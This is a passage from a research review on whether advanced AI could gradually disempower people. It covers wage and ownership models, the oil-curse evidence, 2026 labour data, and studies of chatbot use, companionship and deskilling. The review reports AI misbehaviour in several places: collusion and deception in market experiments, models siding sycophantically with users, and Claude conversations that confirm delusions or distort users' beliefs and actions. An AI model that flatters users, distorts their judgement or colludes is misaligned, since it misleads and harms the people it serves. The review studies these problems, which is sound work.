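Laboratory experiments can show that a failure is possible and, if researchers change one condition at a time, help explain why it happens, but they can't show how common it would be in a whole economy. Real markets have new competitors, customers who complain, managers who change their AI's instructions and regulators who investigate. They also have many people who would profit from collusion or deception and would look for ways to succeed at it. Because the experiments leave all this out, they could overstate or understate the risk.

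Evidence from real markets covers some of what the simulations leave out. Hammond and colleagues describe how German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, which investigations found raised margins by 28 per cent in local markets with two competitors. The algorithms were simpler than today's language models, but real drivers paid the higher prices. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 study which found that margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. AI may not have caused the faster growth, since successful firms may be more likely to adopt it.

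To learn whether AI makes bargaining easier, researchers need to compare AIs with people facing the same problem, not just watch AIs bargain. A more decisive experiment would give groups of people real money and shared problems, such as dividing the cost of a filter or managing a fishery. Researchers would randomly assign groups to negotiate for themselves, use AI advisers, or let AI delegates decide. They would repeat the test with weaker and stronger models, with and without binding commitments, and with some groups whose members had unequal AIs. Some deals would also affect outsiders who took no part in the negotiations.

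If stronger delegates closed more of the gap without making outsiders worse off, even when they could race to commit, that would support the optimistic view. If they reached fewer deals, or reached them mainly by harming others, that would support the pessimistic one. Running the experiment for months would show whether people corrected bad results by changing their AIs' instructions. But the researchers would still set the rules, whereas in a real economy the winners can use their money to change them.

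## Whether economies and states keep serving people they do not need

If AI did nearly all the work, wages might collapse, and governments that no longer depended on taxes on wages might stop looking after their citizens. Economists have modelled the effect on wages. Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of the claim about governments, because many of their rulers already depend on oil revenue rather than their citizens' work.

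### Wages that rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Adding a column of numbers takes very little, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal. In this model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises every year, and only people can do the tasks above it.

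The tasks depend on each other, just as a building site with extra bricklayers still needs electricians. Early automation can therefore raise wages, because producing more of everything else makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the workers replaced by machines crowd into those tasks. Eventually there are more people than the human tasks need, and some have to compete with machines for the automated ones. Everyone's wage then falls to what it costs to have a machine do the same work.

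Wages can fall sharply well before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh's model starts with machines able to do about 61 per cent of tasks and workers receiving 66 per cent of all income. Their equations imply that, if the stock of machines never grew, wages would be 17 per cent below their starting level once machines could do 70 per cent of tasks and 56 per cent below it at 80 per cent. At about 82 per cent, wages would reach a floor 64 per cent below their starting level.

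People would respond to automation by investing in more machines, which would raise the value of the work that only humans can do. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year | They rise steadily, and output grows by about 2 per cent a year |
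| Full automation in 20 years | All tasks | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do the last tasks |
| Full automation in 5 years | All tasks | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The effect on wages depends mainly on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse, however much people save. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages can rise forever, provided automation is not too fast. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the share of tasks reserved for humans must shrink by less than 18 per cent a year. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also warns that wages may fall even if machines never take over every task.

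The tasks people can do seem likely to have a maximum complexity, since human brains have finite computing power. But a society could decide to keep some tasks for people, such as judging a trial or leading a church service. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Slowing automation down would also help workers, but would give up an increasing share of output. Scarce land or minerals would hold back growth and deepen the fall in wages.

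Tasks that machines cannot do also delay the benefits of automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls these tasks "weak links". A computer can do a calculation in an instant, for example, but somebody still has to decide which calculation to do. He expects the large gains to come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these links. That would give people more time to prepare, though he warns that the risks may come sooner than the gains, since damaging a single link can do a great deal of harm.

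### Work that nobody would miss

Even if AI could do every job, it would not necessarily be worth using it for every job, because computing power is limited and has other uses. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, starts from this point in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He distinguishes between bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while live music is probably supplementary, since an economy could grow enormously with the same number of concerts.

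In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating.

Wages in this economy cannot exceed the value of the computing power that would replace the worker. Suppose an AI accountant uses computing power that could otherwise produce $40,000 of goods a year. An employer would pay a human accountant up to $40,000, and switch to the AI if the human asked for more. Wages stop rising at that limit while computing power and the economy keep growing, so workers' share of income approaches zero in the long run. For example, if total wages doubled from 60 to 120 while the economy grew from 100 to 12,000, workers' share would fall from 60 per cent to 1 per cent.

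The long run could be a long way off. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all the world's computers. AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, so this comparison is a poor guide to timing. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the paper on their podcast *Justified Posteriors*, published on Empiricrafting. They thought labour's share would probably stay above zero for centuries because people prefer humans to do some kinds of work. Benzell gave a 71 per cent chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today.

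Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up worse off. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. But his baseline is an economy that uses no computing power, and today's workers already earn more than they would in such an economy because they use machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is the same as it would be if machines could do nothing. So wages could meet Restrepo's guarantee and still be far below today's.

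The guarantee also covers only total wages, so some workers could lose heavily. If new algorithms set the pace of change, workers with a particular skill could see their pay drop suddenly when AI learned the last task that only they could do. If a shortage of computing power set the pace, wages would adjust gradually. A zone without AGI would also need land and energy, and the rest of the economy might outbid it for both. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to increase the supply of such resources.

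His title refers to what would happen if people stopped working. Today the economy would collapse if half of them did, but in the AGI economy hardly anyone would notice. Even well-paid workers would then gain nothing by striking, so good wages would not preserve the influence that Kulveit and his co-authors say people get from being needed.

### A boom that later generations pay for

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015) presents a model in which a technological improvement can even make a whole country poorer. People in the model live for two periods of roughly 30 to 40 years each. They work and save when young, then spend everything when old and leave nothing to their children. Some workers write code, which here means any instructions that help machines produce goods. Others provide "prayers", the paper's term for services that machines cannot provide.

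At first, all code becomes useless within a generation. Then an invention keeps 70 per cent of it working a generation later. Code becomes more valuable, and wages rise by 7.6 per cent. One period after the invention, national income peaks at 7.8 per cent above its original level.

But old code keeps accumulating, and the economy needs fewer people to write more. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, describes young programmers as competing with dead ones. In the long run, wages fall 24.8 per cent below their original level. The young then have less to save, and they spend part of their savings on the rights to old code instead of on new machinery. The economy ends up with over 50 per cent more code and 65 per cent less machinery, and national income is 4.2 per cent lower than at the start. People who were young at the time of the invention gain the equivalent of a 14.2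 per cent rise in lifetime welfare, while those born much later lose 16.5 per cent.

Low saving causes this result. The young in this simulation save 20 per cent of their resources. When Benzell and colleagues raise that to 85 per cent and change nothing else, national income ends up 16.8 per cent higher instead, although wages are still 2.2 per cent lower. Few people could save that much, so the comparison mainly helps to identify the cause. The decline also disappears if code can fully substitute for machinery.

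Kotlikoff contrasts this with a well-known 2018 model by Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which households care about their descendants as they do about themselves and so plan as if they would live forever. People who profit from automation then leave their wealth to those who lose from it. Korinek and Suh's household plans the same way, so their model could not produce this kind of decline. Kotlikoff sees hardly any evidence that people are so generous to later generations. Some parents leave large estates, but mostly to children who would have been comfortable anyway, so the assumption probably fits rich and poor families differently.

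Governments could make up for what parents do not leave their children. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) find in *Robots* that low saving makes robots more likely to harm young workers and later generations, and that redistribution between generations can ensure that every generation benefits. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots make people poorer, while large ones make them richer.

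*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models a different way in which mediocre automation does harm. Junior jobs teach people the skills they need for senior ones. If a machine is only just good enough for a company to prefer it to a trainee, the company saves very little, but the economy later has fewer experienced workers and long-run output falls. If the machine is much better than the trainee, output and welfare rise despite the lost training.

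Another common worry is that nobody will be able to buy what the machines produce. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. When machines take over both jobs, the workers have no income. The owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so most of the machines stand idle. In a numerical version of the example, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 per cent, prices fall by 30 per cent, and output falls by almost half.

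Imas nevertheless thinks that advanced AI will probably not shrink the economy. For it to shrink, the owners would have to run out of things they wanted to buy, their savings would have to sit unused instead of paying for new machines, and governments would have to do nothing while most people lost their incomes. He considers this combination too extreme, though weaker demand could still slow growth. Companies could also keep buying from one another, as in Alexander's story of the steel and robot makers. An automated economy is therefore more likely to grow without most people than to collapse for lack of their spending.

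### Owning the machines

Whether people become poor when wages fall depends on whether they own capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household does all the work and owns all the capital, so it becomes very rich even as its wages collapse. The model predicts wages, but it can't show who would become poor if some people owned no capital.

Ownership would make people rich but might not keep them in charge. Suppose people hold 90 per cent of all wealth, and automated companies that nobody controls hold the other 10 per cent. All wealth earns 20 per cent a year. People spend a quarter of their returns, so their wealth grows by 15 per cent a year, while the companies reinvest everything and grow by 20 per cent.

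| Years from now | People's wealth compared with today | People's share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 90 per cent |
| 25 | 33 times | 76 per cent |
| 50 | 1,084 times | 52 per cent |
| 100 | about 1.2 million times | 11 per cent |

After 50 years, people are over 1,000 times richer and are about to own less than half of the economy. Their smaller share would matter most where they had to compete with the companies, as they might for land and political influence.

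People could slow or prevent this decline. If they spent only 1 point a year, they would still hold about 80 per cent after a century, which is why Christiano, who assumed very high saving, considered the cost of supporting people so small. A government could also tax the companies' wealth at just under 4 per cent a year and give the money to people who invested it. This would keep the shares at 90 and 10 per cent indefinitely, as long as people still controlled the government.

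The illustration also treats people as one owner, but many have almost no wealth, and 90 per cent of an economy is no help to someone who owns none of it. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Imas favours a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of the public, and cites the Alaska Permanent Fund, built from the state's oil revenue. These proposals would spread the income but leave people relying on the state to distribute it, as Kulveit and his co-authors warn.

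The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in his 2025 essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owning capital secures power only while the owner can use it well. In his view, when AIs understand the economy far better than their owners and make the economic decisions, the owners become like the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats started with much of the country's wealth but lost their leading position to people who knew how to run factories.

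The comparison with aristocrats supports only part of his argument. An owner today does not need to understand any business, because an index fund holds a small share of every large company and earns roughly the average return. When cheap foreign grain arrived in the late nineteenth century, British landowners with their whole fortune in farmland suffered, but those who also held railway shares and city property could do well. Christiano and Greenblatt would add that an aligned AI manager would look after its owner's interests better than most human managers do.

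Index fund investors have little control, though. They receive the profits, but the fund's managers usually cast the votes at shareholder meetings. Many aristocrats likewise still had large estates in 1911, when the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws. Millidge is therefore more convincing about control than about income. His argument would be weaker if owners could tell their AI managers what they wanted and check that they were getting it, but few shareholders try to do that even with human managers.

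Whatever people own, they also need a government that protects their property. Korinek and Suh, Restrepo, and Benzell and colleagues all assume this protection, so their models cannot show whether it would last.

### Oil money and democracy

A government funded by oil has some of the independence from its citizens that AI might give other governments. It can collect money from a few wells and pipelines without taxing its citizens much or needing them to be productive. If governments serve people because they need them, oil-rich countries should be less democratic than others.

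In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that those that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and other factors. He suggested three reasons. Low taxes and generous spending may leave people with less reason to demand a say in government. Governments can also use oil money to pay for police and soldiers to suppress those who demand one anyway. Finally, a country can grow rich on oil without developing the education and skilled jobs that help people organise.

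The comparison between countries has a weakness. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil, and a country with a weak government may depend on oil because it failed to develop any other industry. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to depend more on oil and minerals, and many of their calculations suggested that countries became less authoritarian.

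Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hid an important change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments in many countries then took over the industry and began to receive the money. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil had harmed democracy since about 1980, though not before. If they are right, a valuable resource does little damage to democracy until rulers receive the income from it.

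Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) separated the effect of oil from that of a country's other conditions by looking at discoveries, which depend partly on geological luck. Tsui estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, left a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after thirty years. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015) that oil helped dictatorships survive more by protecting them from rival would-be dictators than by preventing democracy. Oil also increased military spending, which may have deterred coups.

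Together, these studies suggest that oil money has probably helped autocrats since the 1970s, though researchers still disagree about how much and how. There is less reason to think that it destroys established democracies. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one.

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care and well-paid government jobs but little say in how the country is run, which resembles what Kulveit and his co-authors call relative disempowerment. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family became rich from oil while much of the population stayed poor. Rulers who do not need taxes from their citizens may still look after them because they fear revolt or feel obliged to, but the citizens cannot count on it.

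The Gulf states also show that an economy can need workers without giving them much influence. Only about one in ten residents of Qatar is a citizen, and foreigners do most of the work. The economy would stop without them, but they cannot vote, and if one complains, the employer can hire a replacement from abroad. People gain influence from their work only if they can withhold it together or have legal rights to protect them.

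### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in a series of essays called *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Like Kulveit and his co-authors, they argue that governments invest in their citizens partly because productive citizens make them richer and stronger. The curse is that powerful people and institutions will have much less reason to invest in citizens once AI supplies most of the wealth.

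They propose to break the curse by developing technology that prevents AI disasters without concentrating power, spreading useful AI to ordinary people so that they stay economically relevant, and strengthening democratic institutions.

The analogy with oil is too pessimistic in some respects. Oil money often goes straight to the government because the state owns the oil. Most AI income goes to private companies, and a government has to pass taxes to get it. Andersen and Ross's evidence suggests that this difference matters, though the companies could use the money to gain political influence. Many of the countries building advanced AI are also established democracies, where the evidence for an oil curse is weakest. These countries would have some time to write rules about the income before they depended on it.

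An AI industry also depends on more suppliers than an oil field does. A government can guard a few wells, but an AI industry needs imported chips, electricity and software, which foreign suppliers could threaten to withhold. Such threats would restrain rulers, but for the benefit of the suppliers, who might not care how the rulers treated their citizens.

In other respects, the analogy is too optimistic. Even the richest oil state still needs soldiers, tax collectors and engineers, all of whom AI might replace. Workers with few prospects at home can sometimes move to a country that needs them, but if AI replaced people everywhere, they would have nowhere to go. Oil states also buy their medicines, aircraft and weapons from economies that depend on educated workers, so there has always been a reason to educate people somewhere.

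The evidence from oil therefore supports a limited version of the claim, that governments with an independent income can stay undemocratic for longer and that some of them neglect their people. We cannot infer from it what a long-established democracy would do if its citizens' work lost nearly all its value, because that has never happened.

### Jobs and automation in late 2026

So far, AI has changed some jobs much more than it has changed whole economies. The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* cites early research from 2026 which found that companies that use AI become more productive but replace workers with capital, and that labour's share of income falls. The direction of these changes matches the models' predictions. But labour's share was declining in many countries long before chatbots appeared, so it is hard to tell how much of any recent fall is due to AI.

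The clearest signs concern young people. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general. Companies may have cut junior posts for other reasons, such as earlier overhiring. If AI is the cause and the savings are small, this could be the loss of training that Asriyan and colleagues describe.

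Estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, in which 69 per cent of businesses reported using it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the US Census Bureau's figure rose only from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. The surveys used different questions and sampled different companies, so the Census Bureau's figure is more useful for showing how fast AI use is growing than for correcting the 69 per cent estimate.

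Using AI is also very different from depending on it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Luck's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* describes a similar pattern in the American economy. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent over the year to early 2026, but productivity grew by just 0.07 per cent after an adjustment for how intensively businesses were using their existing staff and equipment.

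Software development may show why. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one step in making a program that people want, and the other steps are weak links of the kind Jones describes.

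AI companies report much greater changes in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, compared with under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and the company used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude was leading. OpenAI claims to have built an automated research intern, but people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

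These companies know their tools better than anyone and have every reason to use them, so they are probably ahead of other employers. Yet they still employ large numbers of people. That may be little comfort, because in the 20-year scenario of Korinek and Suh's model, wages are still rising in the early years, when machines have already taken over many tasks, and collapse only later.

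## Whether people give up judgement, company and purpose to AI

People can hand over parts of their lives to AI long before an employer replaces them with it. They can ask a chatbot whether to leave a partner, talk to it instead of to friends, or let it do the skilled part of their work. Most research on these habits dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it used models that developers have since replaced. Researchers have studied life without work for far longer.

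### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The RAND model counts who can decide an outcome, whereas Sharma and colleagues ask whether a person's choices are still their own. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they believe false things about their situation, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act against their own values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when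 they care more about wildlife. It might also draft a public comment for them that does not express their view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who relies on satellite navigation to drive, for instance, still chooses where to go.

A conversation rarely reveals what someone deeply values, so the researchers mainly measured whether it had the potential to disempower the user. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It was supposed to choose "severe" if, for example, the Claude in the conversation had confirmed a delusion or the user had let that Claude make decisions in many areas of life.

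| What the rating model looked for | How often it found it |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or to distort actions | Each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048 per cent |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018 per cent |
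| A user in a severely vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships because of them. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Moderate cases were much more common than severe ones. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

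These rates are rough. When people checked a sample, over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs, but this counts "severe" as a match for "moderate". Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated 0.05 per cent of all conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, about two-thirds of the apparent cases would be mistakes. The study could also have missed cases, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may never go back to tell it.

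A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected. If severe distortion of beliefs happened at random, someone who had 1,000 conversations would have a 53 per cent chance of at least one such case, but if it happened mostly to a few vulnerable people, nearly everyone else would escape it. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so they could not count the people affected. But they found more potential for harm where users were vulnerable, attached to Claude or dependent on it, which suggests that the cases are concentrated among such users.

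To look for a trend, they rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise took several months, so the models probably don't fully explain it. Personal topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

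Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. They stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users did not know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its AI to win approval could therefore make the problem worse. Researchers tested this with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest had little effect on how common disempowering replies were.

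Sharma and colleagues argue that competition links these private choices to the fate of whole societies. They expect people to face competition from teams of humans and AIs before they face it from AIs working alone. For example, a consultant who lets an AI choose the recommendations might write reports twice as fast as one who thinks them through. If clients prefer the faster consultant, more business decisions will follow the AI's priorities, even though a human signs every report.

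However, they accept that the process Kulveit and his co-authors describe could happen without any of this. An honest AI that distorted nobody's beliefs could still do all the work and leave people with no influence. Software, for example, accounted for about 40 per cent of the conversations and had some of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential, yet Anthropic says AI has taken over a great deal of human work in that field.

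### Flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a flattering AI changes what people think or do, which users' ratings cannot show. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other users had voted that each poster was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

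They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering AI reply or one that agreed with the critics. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. The flattered participants were more convinced that they were right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. Yet they rated the AI's replies about 9 per cent higher and were more willing to use it again.

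The effect on making amends was modest in the real conflicts, which are the better evidence. Participants reported only what they intended to do, immediately after the chat. Both groups also talked to an AI, so part of the difference may be due to the less flattering version making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been.

People follow some of the advice an AI gives them, but not all of it. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites work by Landes and colleagues, who found that people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This reluctance gives people some protection against a careless AI, but less against one that can give good reasons for any advice.

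### Company

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

The differences in loneliness, measured on a scale from 1 to 4, were tiny. The two voices had coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 compared with text. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, with a coefficient of 0.03. People who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot, but participants chose how long to chat, so lonely people may have chatted more. Many participants may not have been looking for company, since they received $100 for completing the study,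 according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

Everyone in that trial used a chatbot, so it could not show whether they would have been better off without one. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) made that comparison in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a popular AI companion, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, although a trial of this size could miss a small effect. People who thought of Replika as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, but the measure combined helpful effects with harmful ones.

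For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of Meta's Llama 3.1 model so that some versions were warm and personal, as if trying to befriend people, and others were cold and formal. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version every weekday, while 1,506 others had a single conversation.

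At first, people found the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder when their conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the warm versions. These results suggest a difference between wanting something and liking it, a distinction that Turchin and Denkenberger's account of wireheading also relies on. The attachment was mild, though, and people with a warm version scored an average of 6 points higher on sadness at parting. Moderately warm versions appealed most, so a company would not necessarily attract more customers by making its AI as affectionate as possible. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological and social health after four weeks.

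Harm may take longer than a month to develop. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using chatbots intensively spent less time with others in person, which was associated with lower well-being.

Someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through lost company. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they could not establish which came first. People may have turned to a chatbot because they had already lost touch with friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original users did not take part in the follow-up, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

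For someone with nobody to talk to, an AI may be better than nothing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. It also describes a study in which texting a human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. A human friend can also introduce a person to other people.

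### Skills

Some of the most direct evidence on lost skills comes from endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. AI can mark suspicious spots on their screens. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the next three months, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

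A fall of 6 percentage points would matter to patients, but AI may not have caused it. The study was observational, so nobody chose at random which examinations would use AI. Patients in the later months may have been healthier, or doctors may have saved the AI for those who seemed most at risk.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after using AI. They measured how often the endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Inexperienced endoscopists found one in 31.9 per cent of examinations before using AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The rates for experienced endoscopists hardly changed, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found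 no significant loss or gain of skill once the endoscopists stopped using AI.

The Norwegian results do not refute the Polish study. For experienced doctors, they are statistically compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors were also still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may lose some skill while they use AI and recover it afterwards. Such a loss would be a problem during a power failure, but it would not be permanent.

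A profession could lose a skill for good if its trainees never learned it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that trainees who learned with AI later did better, but it studied only six endoscopists. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, some of whom had access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower in a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

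### Life without work

Jahoda believed that a job gives people much more than a wage, and studies of unemployment mostly support her. *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed them over time. It found psychological problems in 34 per cent of unemployed people and 16 per cent of employed people. Poor mental health can lead people to lose their jobs, but distress also rose when people lost work and fell when they found it. Money matters too, since the harm was greater in countries with weak unemployment protection.

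In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German men over several years and found that unemployment reduced their satisfaction with life far more than the lost income could explain.

Retirement also ends paid work, but it doesn't usually do as much damage as unemployment. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their daily lives changed little. Satisfaction changed much less among people who retired from a job. This suggests that unemployed people suffer partly because others expect them to work. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) supports this explanation. It found that unemployment hurt people in Britain less when more of those around them were also out of work. If AI took nearly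 everyone's job, much of the shame of being unemployed might disappear.

Trials of guaranteed income have not found that it makes people miserable. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month for two years, and they later reported higher life satisfaction than a comparison group (7.3 out of 10 compared with 6.8), though most people in both groups did not answer the survey. In an American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) found that the larger payment reduced employment by about 2 percentage points and working time by a little over an hour a week. Stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the benefit then faded.

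Most of the Americans kept working, and both groups knew the payments would end. Neither trial can show how people would live if they had an income for life and no employer needed them.

An experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh came closer, because they had very few opportunities to work. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) offered some refugees paid work and gave others a similar amount of money without requiring work. The work improved psychological well-being, but the money alone did not. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue without pay. The refugees had lost their homes as well as their livelihoods, so people in a rich and peaceful country might find other things to do more easily. Still, the result is reason to doubt that an income would be enough.

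### How many people are withdrawing

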